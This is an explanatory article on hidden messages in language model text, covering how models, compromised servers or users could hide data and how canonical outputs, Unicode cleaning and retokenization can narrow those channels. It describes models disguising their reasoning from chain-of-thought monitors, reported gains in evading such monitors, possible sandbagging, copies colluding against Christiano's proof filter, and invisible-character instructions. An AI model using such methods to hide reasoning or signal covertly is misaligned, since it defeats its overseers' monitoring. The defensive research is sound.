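# Restricting output channels and detecting hidden messages in language model text

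## How model text can carry a hidden message, and who might send one

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, so that an onlooker does not suspect there is a message. Encryption makes a message unreadable but does not hide its existence, so a censor can still block it. People have hidden messages in writing for centuries, for instance in the first letters of successive lines of a poem. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have greatly expanded the ways to do this. A model can write fluently on almost any subject, and at most points in a sentence, several different words would fit well. Whoever controls which of those words appears can encode a message in the sequence of choices.

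Researchers call text with a hidden message "stego text" and text without one "cover text". Testing a text for a hidden message is called steganalysis. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, counted 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 methods of detecting them. The sender may be a person trying to get around a censor, a hacked server that leaks data, or a model whose developers rely on reading its output to check what it is doing. The main defenses are narrowing the choices open to the sender, looking for signs that those choices carry a message, and paraphrasing, in which a second model rewords the text before it reaches the receiver.

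### Tokens, samplers and seeds

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary commonly holds a hundred thousand or more of them. At each step the model uses all the text so far, including the user's prompt, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one.

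Once the model has computed the probabilities, a separate program called the sampler picks the token. Suppose the text so far is "The weather will be" and only four continuations are possible: "mild" with probability 1/2, "warm" with 1/4, and "pleasant" and "fine" with 1/8 each. The sampler assigns each word a stretch of the line from 0 to 1. "Mild" gets 0 to 0.5, "warm" gets 0.5 to 0.75, and the other two words share the rest. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.61, which is in the stretch for "warm", it adds that word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. Operators can change the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even, or use greedy decoding, which skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token.

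The sampler usually computes its random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, using a fixed procedure whose results look random. Anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt with the same settings and seed should therefore get the same text, unless small numerical differences between machines change it.

### How many bits fit into a choice

A sender who controls the sampler can use a message instead of a random number to choose each word. The sender first encrypts the message into a string of bits that looks random, then assigns a code to each word the model offers, such as 0 for "mild", 10 for "warm", 110 for "pleasant" and 111 for "fine". If the next bits are 10, the sender outputs "warm" and assigns new codes to the model's options for the following word. The receiver runs the same model on the same prompt, gets the same options and probabilities, and converts the words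 back into bits.

Half of all random bit strings begin with 0, a quarter with 10, an eighth with 110 and an eighth with 111. Each word therefore turns up exactly as often as it would under honest sampling. The average yield per choice is

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits.

This number is the entropy of the choice, or its average uncertainty in bits. The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of all the options. No code can hide more without changing how often the words occur. A sender could hide 2 bits each time by using all four words equally often, but "mild" would then drop from half of the cases to a quarter, while "pleasant" and "fine" would become twice as common. Capacity, the largest number of hidden bits that a text or a token can carry, therefore depends on the conditions. Here it is 1.75 bits if the word frequencies must stay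 the same, and 2 bits if they can change.

A hundred such choices would carry 175 bits, or about 22 letters at eight bits a letter. In real text, the entropy varies more from token to token. When a model gives one token a probability of 99.9 percent, as it might for the last word of "The capital of France is Paris", the entropy is only about 0.011 bits, and a sender needs almost ninety such positions to hide one bit. Real probabilities are also rarely exact halves and quarters. Some methods handle this by treating the encrypted message as one long binary fraction and using it in place of the sampler's random draws.

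### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard scenario in 1984. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden, Eve, reads every letter and will end the correspondence and punish them if she sees anything suspicious. Yan and colleagues describe the modern version as three procedures. The first generates a secret key for Alice and Bob to share. The second uses the key, the message and the preceding text to produce a stego text, which contains the hidden message. The third recovers the message from the stego text. When a language model writes the letters, Alice and Bob normally share the model and the prompt as well.

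Alice's best option is distribution-preserving encoding, which hides the message in text that follows exactly the probabilities of ordinary model output. Any given letter is then as likely to come from Alice as from the same model with nothing to hide. Eve can only guess from the text alone, so long as she cannot tell the encrypted bits from random ones. The four-word code above has this property. Yan and colleagues compare six methods with security proofs, four of which have it at every step. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes one of the four, and its detection tests matched the theory. The researchers trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa as detectors, and they were right about half the time, no better than chance. Three human judges who read a mix of 250 stego texts and 250 cover texts also did badly.

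The guarantee applies only when Alice's letter is compared with output from the same model, so the letter may still attract attention where Eve expects a human author. Decoding can also fail. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so Bob may not recover the exact tokens Alice used, and two machines can compute slightly different probabilities from the same model. Either mismatch can garble the message, and Yan and colleagues list both among the engineering problems the field is now working on.

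### Who sends and who receives

Alice produces the text and hides the message herself, but in a working AI system the model, the server and the people who send requests all affect the text, and a hidden message can enter through any of them. A defense that stops one sender may not stop another.

A compromised server runs the model for its owner, but an attacker also controls it through malicious code or a dishonest employee. The model computes its token probabilities as usual, and the server then chooses tokens that encode the attacker's message, as in the four-word code. The server can hide up to the full entropy of the text without changing any token frequencies, and it can send any data it can access, from customer records to parts of the model itself.

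An outsider who cannot alter the sampler may still control its seed or settings. Some services let customers choose the temperature or supply a seed, and the sampler then works as designed on those inputs. This gives the customer some influence over which of the possible texts appears, and the value of the seed can itself be the message.

The model itself can send a hidden message through the probabilities it assigns, even when the server and the seed are both uncompromised. To begin a sentence with the letter s, for example, it can give nearly all the probability to words that begin with s, so an uncompromised sampler will almost certainly pick one. The entropy of the sampler's choices does not limit such a model, because the message is already in the probabilities before sampling. Greedy decoding would leave the message intact, and recomputing the text from the recorded seed on a trusted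 machine would reveal no discrepancy. Ordinary output is also harder to define in this case, since the suspicious probabilities are the model's own and an investigator may have no clean version of the model to compare them with.

Receivers also differ in what they can see and how they can decode it. An outside accomplice can hold a secret key and a copy of the model and take weeks to decode a message, but sees only the text that leaves the system. Another model, such as a second agent on the same project, may see internal messages that outsiders don't. It must share a convention with the sender, which could come from instructions, joint training, or the two being copies of each other.

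A model can also send hidden messages to itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the trace serves as working memory. Developers monitor these traces, largely using other models, to catch bad intentions early. This monitoring would fail if a trace could carry one line of thought while appearing to be about something else. The model would not need another party or an agreed key, and the message would not have to leave the system.

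### How well current models hide messages unaided

A compromised server can run any published method for hiding messages, so it can hide them as well as the software allows. A model without such software has to plan its text around the message as it writes.

Even small models can hide a short message in their replies fairly often when given a rule for encoding it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a series of everyday requests, each with a private message and one of six encoding rules, and collected 7,200 replies. One rule was to spell the message in the first letters of the sentences. Gemini placed every letter correctly in 374 of 400 replies, Claude in 221 and GPT in 210. When the rule used only every second sentence, Gemini succeeded in 338 replies and Claude in 262, but GPT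 succeeded in only 17, mostly because its replies had too few sentences. Such a code is slow because each letter carries at most 4.7 bits, or about a quarter of a bit per token with one letter per twenty-token sentence.

The same experiment also tested whether models could read hidden messages. In 158 replies, nearly all of them written by Gemini, the word lengths encoded the message. Given the same rule, Gemini recovered 157 of these messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. Gemini probably succeeded partly by guessing. When the researchers changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 replies, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four. These counts measure only whether a message got through, and a reader looking for hidden messages might have noticed many of the replies.

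The evidence on reasoning traces is mostly indirect. Researchers give a model a question and an instruction about its trace, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters, and count how often the trace complies. The idea is that a model that cannot follow an open instruction like this probably cannot disguise its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published a study of more than 13,000 such tasks, which concluded that the models of the time struggled to control their traces even after learning that someone was monitoring them. Press accounts disagree about the top score. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives a range of 0.1 to 15.4 percent across 13 models, while The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* puts the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 36.1 percent. The Decoder reports that most models stayed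 below 10 percent, but followed comparable instructions in their final answers between 37.8 and 69.3 percent of the time.

Newer models have made that result out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for what was then the company's strongest public model, reported scores on the same tasks. Because long traces are harder to control, OpenAI compared traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, against 16.1 percent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to fill its trace with a description of a sunlit desk, and it did so while still answering a history question correctly. In its own test, the UK government's AI Security Institute found compliance of 93 percent for Astra and 48 percent for Sol, and compliance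 fell markedly over longer stretches of reasoning.

OpenAI has not established the cause. In the March study, further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was associated with less control over the trace, but Astra's control increased during that training. The trend seems to have continued since. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying that in some tests the November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning.

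Compliance varies widely among models whose weights anyone can download. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) measured averages of about 3 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B, 8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 50 percent for GLM-5.2, using a different mix of instructions from OpenAI's. All such averages call for caution because they combine abilities that matter for concealment in different ways. Across twelve models, they found that those better at adding things to a trace or changing its style had a weak tendency to be worse at leaving things out (the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.05 and averaged −0.29). The same models also tended to have traces that were easier to monitor. The caution about averages matters little for the Astra result, because Astra's scores rose on all eight types of instruction that OpenAI used.

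Hiding a chain of reasoning inside unrelated text is much harder than following an instruction about style. OpenAI tested this directly by giving Astra and Sol programming work and, as a side task, mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. The models had to place the numerical answer in their code without a monitor noticing. Neither succeeded. Sol failed almost completely on some problems it could normally solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw the whole record and looked for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time.

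The system card concludes from this that Astra lacks the ability to reason in hidden form. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, says only that the company has seen no evidence of it. This weaker claim fits the experiment better, because a test of ability is informative only if the model tries, and OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it would probably not reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose.

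Hiding finished data takes less skill than hiding the reasoning behind it. In another of OpenAI's tests, both models hid the same confidential quarterly figures in a conference report. Sol used first letters, image metadata and captions. Astra, which has far more control over its reasoning trace, usually put the figures in encoded comments that were easy for the monitor to detect.

Models may also have less reasoning to hide in their text as they become able to solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down. The UK institute estimated the difficulty, expressed in minutes, at which a model solves 50% of mathematics problems this way. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

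## Allowing only one way to write each answer

To hide a message in text, a sender needs at least two acceptable versions of the text to choose between. One defense is to allow only one version. The system's operator defines a canonical output, the single permitted way to write each piece of content, and a trusted program rewrites or rejects anything else. The operator doesn't need to know what code the sender uses. This defense can remove every choice about how the content is written, but the sender may still be able to choose what content to send.

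### Counting the acceptable outputs

If a checker would accept any of N versions of an answer, the sender and an accomplice can number the versions in advance and agree that each number stands for a different message. Choosing one of the N versions conveys at most log₂ N bits, so two versions can carry one bit and 1,024 can carry ten. If the checker accepts only one version, the choice conveys no bits, and the accomplice learns nothing beyond the answer's content.

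Suppose a model reads customer complaints and returns a record of each one in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Each record has eight named fields, including the date, the product and a severity score from 1 to 10. Programs that read JSON normally ignore the order of the fields, so the model can arrange them in any of 8! = 40,320 ways. Its choice of order can hide log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits, per record, which is nearly two letters at eight bits each. If a trusted program sorts the fields alphabetically before the record leaves the system, their order can no longer carry a hidden message.

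Sorting does not affect the values in the fields. If a careful reader could defend a severity of 6, 7 or 8 for the same complaint, the sender can still choose among three acceptable records and so convey log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A free-text comment would carry far more, since a hundred word choices like the one in the weather example come to 175 bits.

The rule gives an upper limit, but a sender who has to keep the usual frequency of each answer can't reach it. If the model would normally score this complaint 7 in 80 percent of cases, and 6 or 8 in 10 percent each, that sender can send at most 0.92 bits, the entropy of the score. An operator who doesn't know whether the sender will keep the usual frequencies should plan for the upper limit of 1.58 bits.

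Whether leaking 1.58 bits per record matters depends on the size of the secret. A sender could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 162 records, which a busy company might produce in an hour. Leaking a model with a trillion parameters, at eight bits per parameter, would take about five trillion records.

Sorting acts on the finished text, so it works regardless of how the sender chose the order. A compromised server, a customer who controls the seed and a model that shapes its own probabilities all lose the same 15.3 bits. But the sorting program must run outside the compromised server, or the attacker can switch it off. Sorting also does not stop a model from sending messages to itself in its reasoning trace.

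### Signatures with only one valid form

Cryptographers first studied this problem for arms control. A country that monitors a treaty may place a measuring station on another country's territory. The host wants to read everything the station transmits, to be sure the station isn't being used to spy, while the monitoring country wants proof that the host has not forged the data. One solution is to encrypt each message so that the host can decrypt it but cannot encrypt a valid message of its own.

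*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) described how the owner could cheat. If two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same reading, the host sees the expected reading either way, but the owner learns one extra bit from which message arrived. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

Digital signatures can provide a much larger hidden channel. A signature is a number that the signer computes from a message and a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, the signer also picks a random number each time, so the same message has a vast number of valid signatures. Simmons showed that a signer can use a hidden message in place of the random number. The signature still passes the check, and an accomplice who knows the signer's secret key can recover the hidden message. A signed message in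 this scheme is about three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, one third protects against forgery, and the last third can carry hidden data, so the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

One remedy is to use signatures that have only one valid form. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015), in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, studied attackers who secretly replace the signing software. They proved that a broad class of signature schemes is vulnerable to such attacks even if signing uses just one random bit. Schemes with exactly one valid signature per message resist them, provided that every signature the replaced software produces passes the public check. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, proved that secretly replacing encryption software is mathematically the same problem as steganography.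 They also state that the amount of randomness an encryption program uses limits how much an attacker can hide. If the program uses 10 random bits, an attacker can reliably hide at most 10 bits in each output.

An output can have more than one valid form even when the software that produces it makes no random choices. Ateniese and colleagues point out that their attacks also work on some signature schemes that always give the same signature for the same message, because other signatures would also pass the check and replacement software can produce one of them. Similarly, an honest server that uses greedy decoding gives one output for each prompt, but someone who sees only the text can't tell whether the server used it. Anyone can, however, check from the text alone that the fields of a record are in alphabetical order.

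A trusted intermediary can also make the choice at random instead of leaving it to the sender. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, designed a protocol in which the sender proves that a message is genuine by answering questions from the receiver. A warden between them mixes random numbers into the sender's answers. The receiver can still verify the proof but can't get a hidden message from the numbers. The equivalent for a JSON record would be to shuffle its fields, which removes as many bits of hidden capacity as sorting them does. However, later readers can't confirm that anyone shuffled them.

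Desmedt's protocol left the sender one bit, because the sender could give an invalid answer and force the warden to stop. Desmedt did not count this as subliminal, since the warden would notice and could punish the sender. A program that rejects bad records also lets the sender signal this way, because an accomplice may be able to observe the rejections. Across 1,000 records, a sender could convey up to 1,000 bits through the pattern of acceptances and rejections. If the operator shuts the system down at the first rejection, the sender can choose only when that happens, if at all, which gives 1,001 possibilities, or about 10 bits. Ateniese and colleagues similarly concluded that, to keep valid signatures working and still prevent forgery, a program that cleans up signatures must be able to shut down permanently when it receives an invalid one.

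### Network wardens and minimal requisite fidelity

A sender on a computer network has similar choices. Data crosses the internet in packets, and some fields in each packet's header are ignored by the receiving computer or accepted in several forms. A device along the route can normalize the traffic by setting unused bits to zero and putting headers in a fixed order. Such a device is called an active warden, while a passive warden only monitors the traffic. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes hidden channels that adjust automatically to get past such filters.

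A warden has to decide how much it can change without spoiling the communication. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of accuracy that is good enough for the users but too low for a hidden message to survive. How well a warden can find that level depends on the material. Network protocols have written specifications, so a warden can work out which details don't affect the receiver and standardize all of them. Fisk and colleagues built such a warden and concluded that it could completely eliminate certain hidden channels. An image has no such specification, so a warden can add only as much noise as viewers will tolerate, and some hidden data may survive.

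A model's answer can contain both structured data and free text. Under the JSON specification, the order of fields doesn't matter, so a program can safely standardize it. No specification defines whether "The customer was upset" and "The customer was annoyed" mean the same thing in a comment. A program that replaced one with the other would be paraphrasing, and it might change something a reader cares about.

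Normalization also takes computing power. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, built a normalizer that processed 100,000 packets per second in memory. They estimated that a version built into the operating system of an ordinary PC could keep up with a connection of 100 megabits per second in each direction. The section *Normalization Tradeoffs* explains that stricter normalization requires the device to remember more about each connection, slows traffic and interferes more with what the two ends are trying to do. Years later, Xing, Kang and Chen, in *NetWarden*, still described the performance loss from existing defenses as a significant barrier to using them in high-speed networks. Sorting a short JSON record takes very little computation compared with generating it with a language model, so for model output the effect of normalization on meaning matters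 more than the computing power it takes.

### Canonical forms for data and code

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, a published standard by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form for JSON. They designed it for digital signatures, which fail if even one character of the signed data changes. The scheme removes all spaces and line breaks between the parts of a record and sorts the fields by name, including those in nested records. It writes each number in only one way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. JSON also allows any letter to be written as a numeric code, and the scheme converts these codes back into letters.

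The scheme doesn't change the order of lists, because order often carries meaning. It also doesn't change text. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen, and the scheme allows both. The next table gives the capacity of some typical choices according to the log₂ N rule.

| Choice open to the sender | Bits before | Bits after |
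|---|---|---|
| Order of eight fields | 15.3 | 0 |
| A space or no space in each of the 32 gaps in an eight-field record | 32 | 0 |
| Zero to seven extra zeros at the end of 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Each letter of a 20-letter name as itself or as a numeric code | at least 20 | 0 |
| Order of a list of five labels | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| One "é", written in either of two ways | 1 | 1 |
| Severity score with three defensible values | 1.58 | 1.58 |

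An operator can close some of the remaining gaps with more rules, such as sorting any list whose order has no meaning and allowing only one way to write accented letters. Optional fields also need a rule, because the scheme treats a record with no "refund" field and a record with an empty one as different data, even though they may mean the same thing to the company.

The operator must also send the canonical version rather than the original. Usually, the sender transmits the record in its original form, and both sides compute the canonical version only to create or check the signature. A record with a message hidden in its spacing would then pass the signature check and reach the accomplice unchanged.

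Canonical JSON can be hard for people to read. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of an address record that lists name, street, city, zip code and state in that order. The canonical form puts everything on one line, with the street first and the name third, which makes errors harder for people to find. A trusted viewer can solve this by displaying every record in the same readable layout. Lost precision is a more serious drawback. The scheme stores numbers in a standard 64-bit format, which rounds 333333333.33333329 to 333333333.3333333 and cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing longer numbers as text.

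Programmers use similar tools on source code, mainly to avoid arguments about style. Formatters such as gofmt for Go and Black for Python standardize indentation and spacing, but neither produces a fully canonical layout. For example, both keep some of the author's blank lines, and each optional blank line can carry one bit of a hidden message.

Layout is also only a small part of what a writer can vary in code. A formatter does not change the variable names, the comments or the order of the functions. Ordering ten functions that work in any order can encode log₂ 10!, or 21.8 bits, and choosing between two good names for each of twenty variables can encode another 20 bits. A stricter program could sort the functions, delete the comments and rename the variables v1, v2 and so on. The code would run as before, but people would find it much harder to understand and maintain.

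Even that would leave different ways of doing the same computation, such as x + x and 2 × x. A program can standardize many such cases but not all. If it could reduce any two programs with the same behavior to the same text, it could also decide whether any two programs behave alike. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this for every pair.

### Christiano's proof filter

Mathematical proofs pose a similar problem, since a theorem usually has many valid proofs. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2010) asked how people could safely get a proof from a highly intelligent AI that wants to harm them. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was unproved at the time. Software can check that a proof is valid, but a valid proof might still contain a threat or a manipulative message. The AI could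 choose the most harmful valid proof it finds.

Christiano's solution was to hide the proof from the readers. The AI gives its proof to a filter, which checks it and reveals only whether it is valid. The filter accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports at the end of that time, so the AI can't send a message through the timing. The operators then reward or punish the AI according to the result, and use a new copy for the next question.

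The operators can reconstruct a whole proof from these yes-or-no answers. Suppose that proofs are strings of zeros and ones, and that the shortest ones the AI can find are 0110, 1011 and 1100. The operators ask for a proof of length 1, then 2, then 3, and get a "no" each time. At length 4 they get a "yes". They then ask for a proof of length 4 that begins with 0, and get another "yes". They get a "no" for 00, so the proof must begin with 01. They get a "no" for 010, which leaves 011, and a "yes" for 0110. After eight questions, the operators have the shortest proof the AI could find and, among those of equal length, the first in alphabetical order. This procedure gives proofs a canonical form, and the AI does not choose which proof the operators get.

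The method takes about two questions for each bit of the proof. A proof of a million bits would need two million questions, which would take 38 years if asked one after another at ten minutes each. Christiano also outlined a much faster version. The operators first find the right length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. They then add random conditions, each of which about half of all possible proofs satisfy. If there are N proofs, about N/2ᵏ remain after k conditions, and the operators use the same halving method to find the k that leaves just one. The filter can then release that proof in full, because no other would pass. For a proof of a trillion bits, each of the two searches takes about 40 questions, for a total of about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours. The result is a random proof instead of the first one, but the AI still doesn't choose it.

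This depends on the AI giving honest answers. The filter checks the proof behind every "yes", but the AI can falsely answer "no" by withholding a proof it has. Christiano argued that a copy that cared most about its own reward would never do this. Commenters objected that the copies might cooperate without communicating, each accepting its punishment so that a harmful proof could get out. By choosing which proofs to withhold, they could lead the operators to any proof they knew. The capacity would again be log₂ N, as if the operators had asked for the proof outright. Christiano later added a note to the post saying that the scheme does not work.

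The filter is another possible weakness because it has to process text from a hostile author. Commenters disagreed about whether anyone could make it free of exploitable errors. One estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. Christiano replied that checking a proof is simple, far easier than finding one, and that secure checkers already exist. The programs that read and sort JSON records have the same risk on a smaller scale.

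### When the content is still a choice

The main objection to canonical forms is that they remove only the choices that don't matter to the reader. A sender who can't choose the order of the fields can still hide a message in their values. If all eight fields in the complaint record had three defensible values each, the choice of values would carry 12.7 bits, almost as much as the 15.3 that sorting removed. Christiano acknowledged a related limit of the proof filter. It can prevent an AI from picking the most harmful solution, but it cannot help if nearly every solution is harmful.

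An operator can narrow the choice of content by asking for less detail. Suppose the complaint record has only two levels of severity, "low" for 1 to 5 and "high" for 6 to 10. A complaint that could reasonably be scored 6, 7 or 8 then has one acceptable value. A complaint that could be scored 4, 5 or 6 has two, so the sender can still hide one bit in borderline cases. The score is also less useful to the company, which can no longer tell an urgent complaint from a fairly serious one.

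A commenter on Christiano's post suggested avoiding the problem by asking only questions with a unique answer. Splitting a number into its prime factors is an example. The number 3,233 is 53 × 61, and no other primes give the same product. If the model must write the smaller factor first, there is only one correct output. A simple program can multiply the factors and confirm that both are prime, even for numbers so large that finding the factors is very hard. The model can still refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, but the program will detect either one.

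A unique correct answer is enough only if someone can check it. Suppose a model has to count the complaints about late delivery among 10,000 letters, and the correct number is 412. If the company would accept any number from 400 to 424 without suspicion, then N, which counts the answers the company would accept, is 25, and the sender can send 4.6 bits. Checking a random sample of outputs would not fully solve the problem, since Ateniese and colleagues note that altered software can behave properly on nearly all inputs and leak secrets on a few.

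Canonical forms also leave no room for explanations. A company that drops the comment field from its complaint records removes most of their capacity to carry hidden messages, but its staff will no longer see why a complaint got a high score, and they may miss mistakes that an explanation would have revealed. The company could let a few trusted reviewers read the comments inside the secure system and send only the scores outside. That would keep the comments from an outside accomplice, but an accomplice among the reviewers could still read them.

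The defense suits few of the tasks that people give to language models. Essays, advice and conversation have many acceptable answers. Some tasks, such as adding up invoices or converting units, have a single answer that a program can easily check, but ordinary software can often do them without a model. That leaves problems such as factoring, where the only correct answer is hard to find but easy to check. Most programming and mathematical research doesn't qualify, because even when a computer can verify the result, there are many correct ways to write it.

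## Restricting characters, tokens and vocabulary

Most answers can't have a single permitted wording, but an operator can still restrict the characters, tokens and words in them. Because the model can choose its phrasing, these limits suit far more tasks than a canonical output does, but they also leave more room for a hidden message.

### Invisible characters

Unicode includes many characters with no visible shape. Some control how neighboring letters join or where a line may break. A sender can insert invisible characters almost anywhere without changing how the page looks.

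*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of hidden instructions to language models, describes two ways to write such instructions in invisible characters. In the first, a zero-width space means 0 and a zero-width non-joiner means 1. Eight of these encode one ordinary character, so the twelve characters of "Reply VIOLET" become 96 invisible ones. The second uses Unicode's tag characters, an obsolete set that mirrors the ordinary keyboard characters, and needs only one per character. Almost no font displays them, but several leading models read them as text and follow instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). Another model can therefore read a message that a human reviewer would not see.

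Each invisible character can carry more information when there are more of them to choose from. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that left no visible trace. A choice among 130 characters carries 7 bits. Unicode also has 256 variation selectors, which adjust the look of the preceding character. According to a document from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, most of them have no visible effect in almost all contexts. A choice among all 256 carries 8 bits, or one byte.

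The visible text does not limit how much data this channel can carry. A sender could hide a thousand bytes by putting a thousand variation selectors after a single letter. But ordinary English text contains almost no such characters, so a program that checks character numbers will find them at once.

Look-alike letters can carry a hidden message. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts, so the choice between them can encode one bit at each "a" in a text. Spacing and punctuation offer similar choices, such as one space or two after a period.

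### What cleaning removes and what it damages

A cleaning program needs several steps, because no single step covers all of these tricks. The first is normalization, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines. The program splits every composite character into its parts, so "é" becomes an "e" and a separate accent, and repeats this until nothing splits further. It then puts the accents on each letter into a fixed order. In the form called NFC, it then recombines the parts wherever a single character for them exists. Both ways of writing "é" now give the same result, which canonical JSON does not ensure. A stricter form, NFKC, also merges characters that share a core meaning but look different, such as the joined "ﬁ" and the separate letters "f" and "i".

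Neither form deletes zero-width characters or replaces a Cyrillic letter with its Latin look-alike. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which studied ways to fool detectors of AI-written text, therefore deleted the zero-width characters and replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs before applying NFKC. This restored 97 percent of documents byte for byte after an attack with zero-width characters. An operator who only wants to block messages does not need full restoration, as long as all versions that look alike come out the same. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), which evaluates defenses against hidden messages from language models, also pairs its invisible-character channel with a cleaning step. However, a look-alike pair missing from the table can still carry a bit each time the letter appears.

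Chatbots usually send replies in pieces, so the program must also normalize the text across the joins. If one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, each piece may be normalized on its own, but together they should form "â".

NFC replaces characters only with equivalents that should always look and behave the same, but NFKC can change the meaning of a text. For example, it turns 2⁵ into 25 and 1¼ into 11/4. It also removes the differences between letter styles that mathematicians use for different quantities, and it merges half-width and full-width Japanese katakana. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

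Deleting every invisible character damages text in some languages and breaks many emoji. In Indic scripts, joiners and non-joiners can force or prevent the merging of letters into combined forms, according to a comment in the source code of the desktop software KDE. Persian uses the non-joiner inside many common words. According to UnicodeFYI's *Emoji ZWJ Sequence*, the family emoji consists of a man, a woman, a girl and a boy linked by three invisible joiners. Without the joiners, it appears as four separate people. UnicodeFYI's *Emoji Sequences* shows that England's flag is a black flag followed by tag characters, so deleting the tags leaves a plain black flag.

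A more careful program would keep a joiner only where a recognized emoji or a script that uses joiners needs it. A service that writes only English could go further and accept only the 95 printable ASCII characters and line breaks. Normalization never changes these, and the only invisible character among the 95 is the ordinary space, so the program would also have to reduce repeated spaces to one. The service would lose the accent in "José".

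If a program removes hidden characters without recording them, it also removes the evidence that someone may have tried to send a message. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version, recording every character removed, and raising an alert when the two versions differ. In program code, where invisible characters are especially suspicious, it recommends displaying them as visible codes.

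### One text, many token sequences

Two texts can match in every character and still differ in their tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "nobody", which a model might write as a single token or as "no" followed by "body". The tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical tokenization. But a model produces tokens one at a time and sometimes produces a different split.

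The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). The phrase "Hello, world" has hundreds (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025). By choosing among 200 splits, a sender could pass 7.6 bits to anyone who sees the tokens, while someone who sees only the text would read the same phrase whichever split the sender chose.

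The model itself is one such reader, and training software is another. *ProRL Agent* (2026), a system for training AI agents, deliberately passes on the original token numbers instead of text, so a later version of the model could learn from splits that no human reviewer sees. Customers may also notice differences in token counts, because companies charge by the token. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked a model to translate the same sentence into German repeatedly. Two of the translations were identical to the last character, but one used 26 tokens and the other 28. A compromised server could use such a difference to send a small message through the bill.

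The remedy is to convert the tokens to text and tokenize the text again. The tokens "no" and "body" become the text "nobody", which the tokenizer turns into a single token. Every other split of the word ends up as the same token, so the choice of split can no longer carry a message. The method works against any sender if a trusted machine does the conversion before the tokens reach their reader. It can't stop a model from sending messages to itself, because the model reads its own tokens as it writes, before they are converted. It also doesn't change the words, and Yan and colleagues list several hiding methods designed to survive the conversion.

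Honest output rarely contains unusual splits. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, checked 2,048 outputs from each of four models in each of three settings. Retokenizing changed 4.1 and 5.2 percent of the smallest model's outputs in two settings with mathematics problems, and at most 0.39 percent in every other case. It never changed more than 0.08 percent of the tokens. A sender can therefore hide very little in the splits without exceeding these rates and becoming easier to detect.

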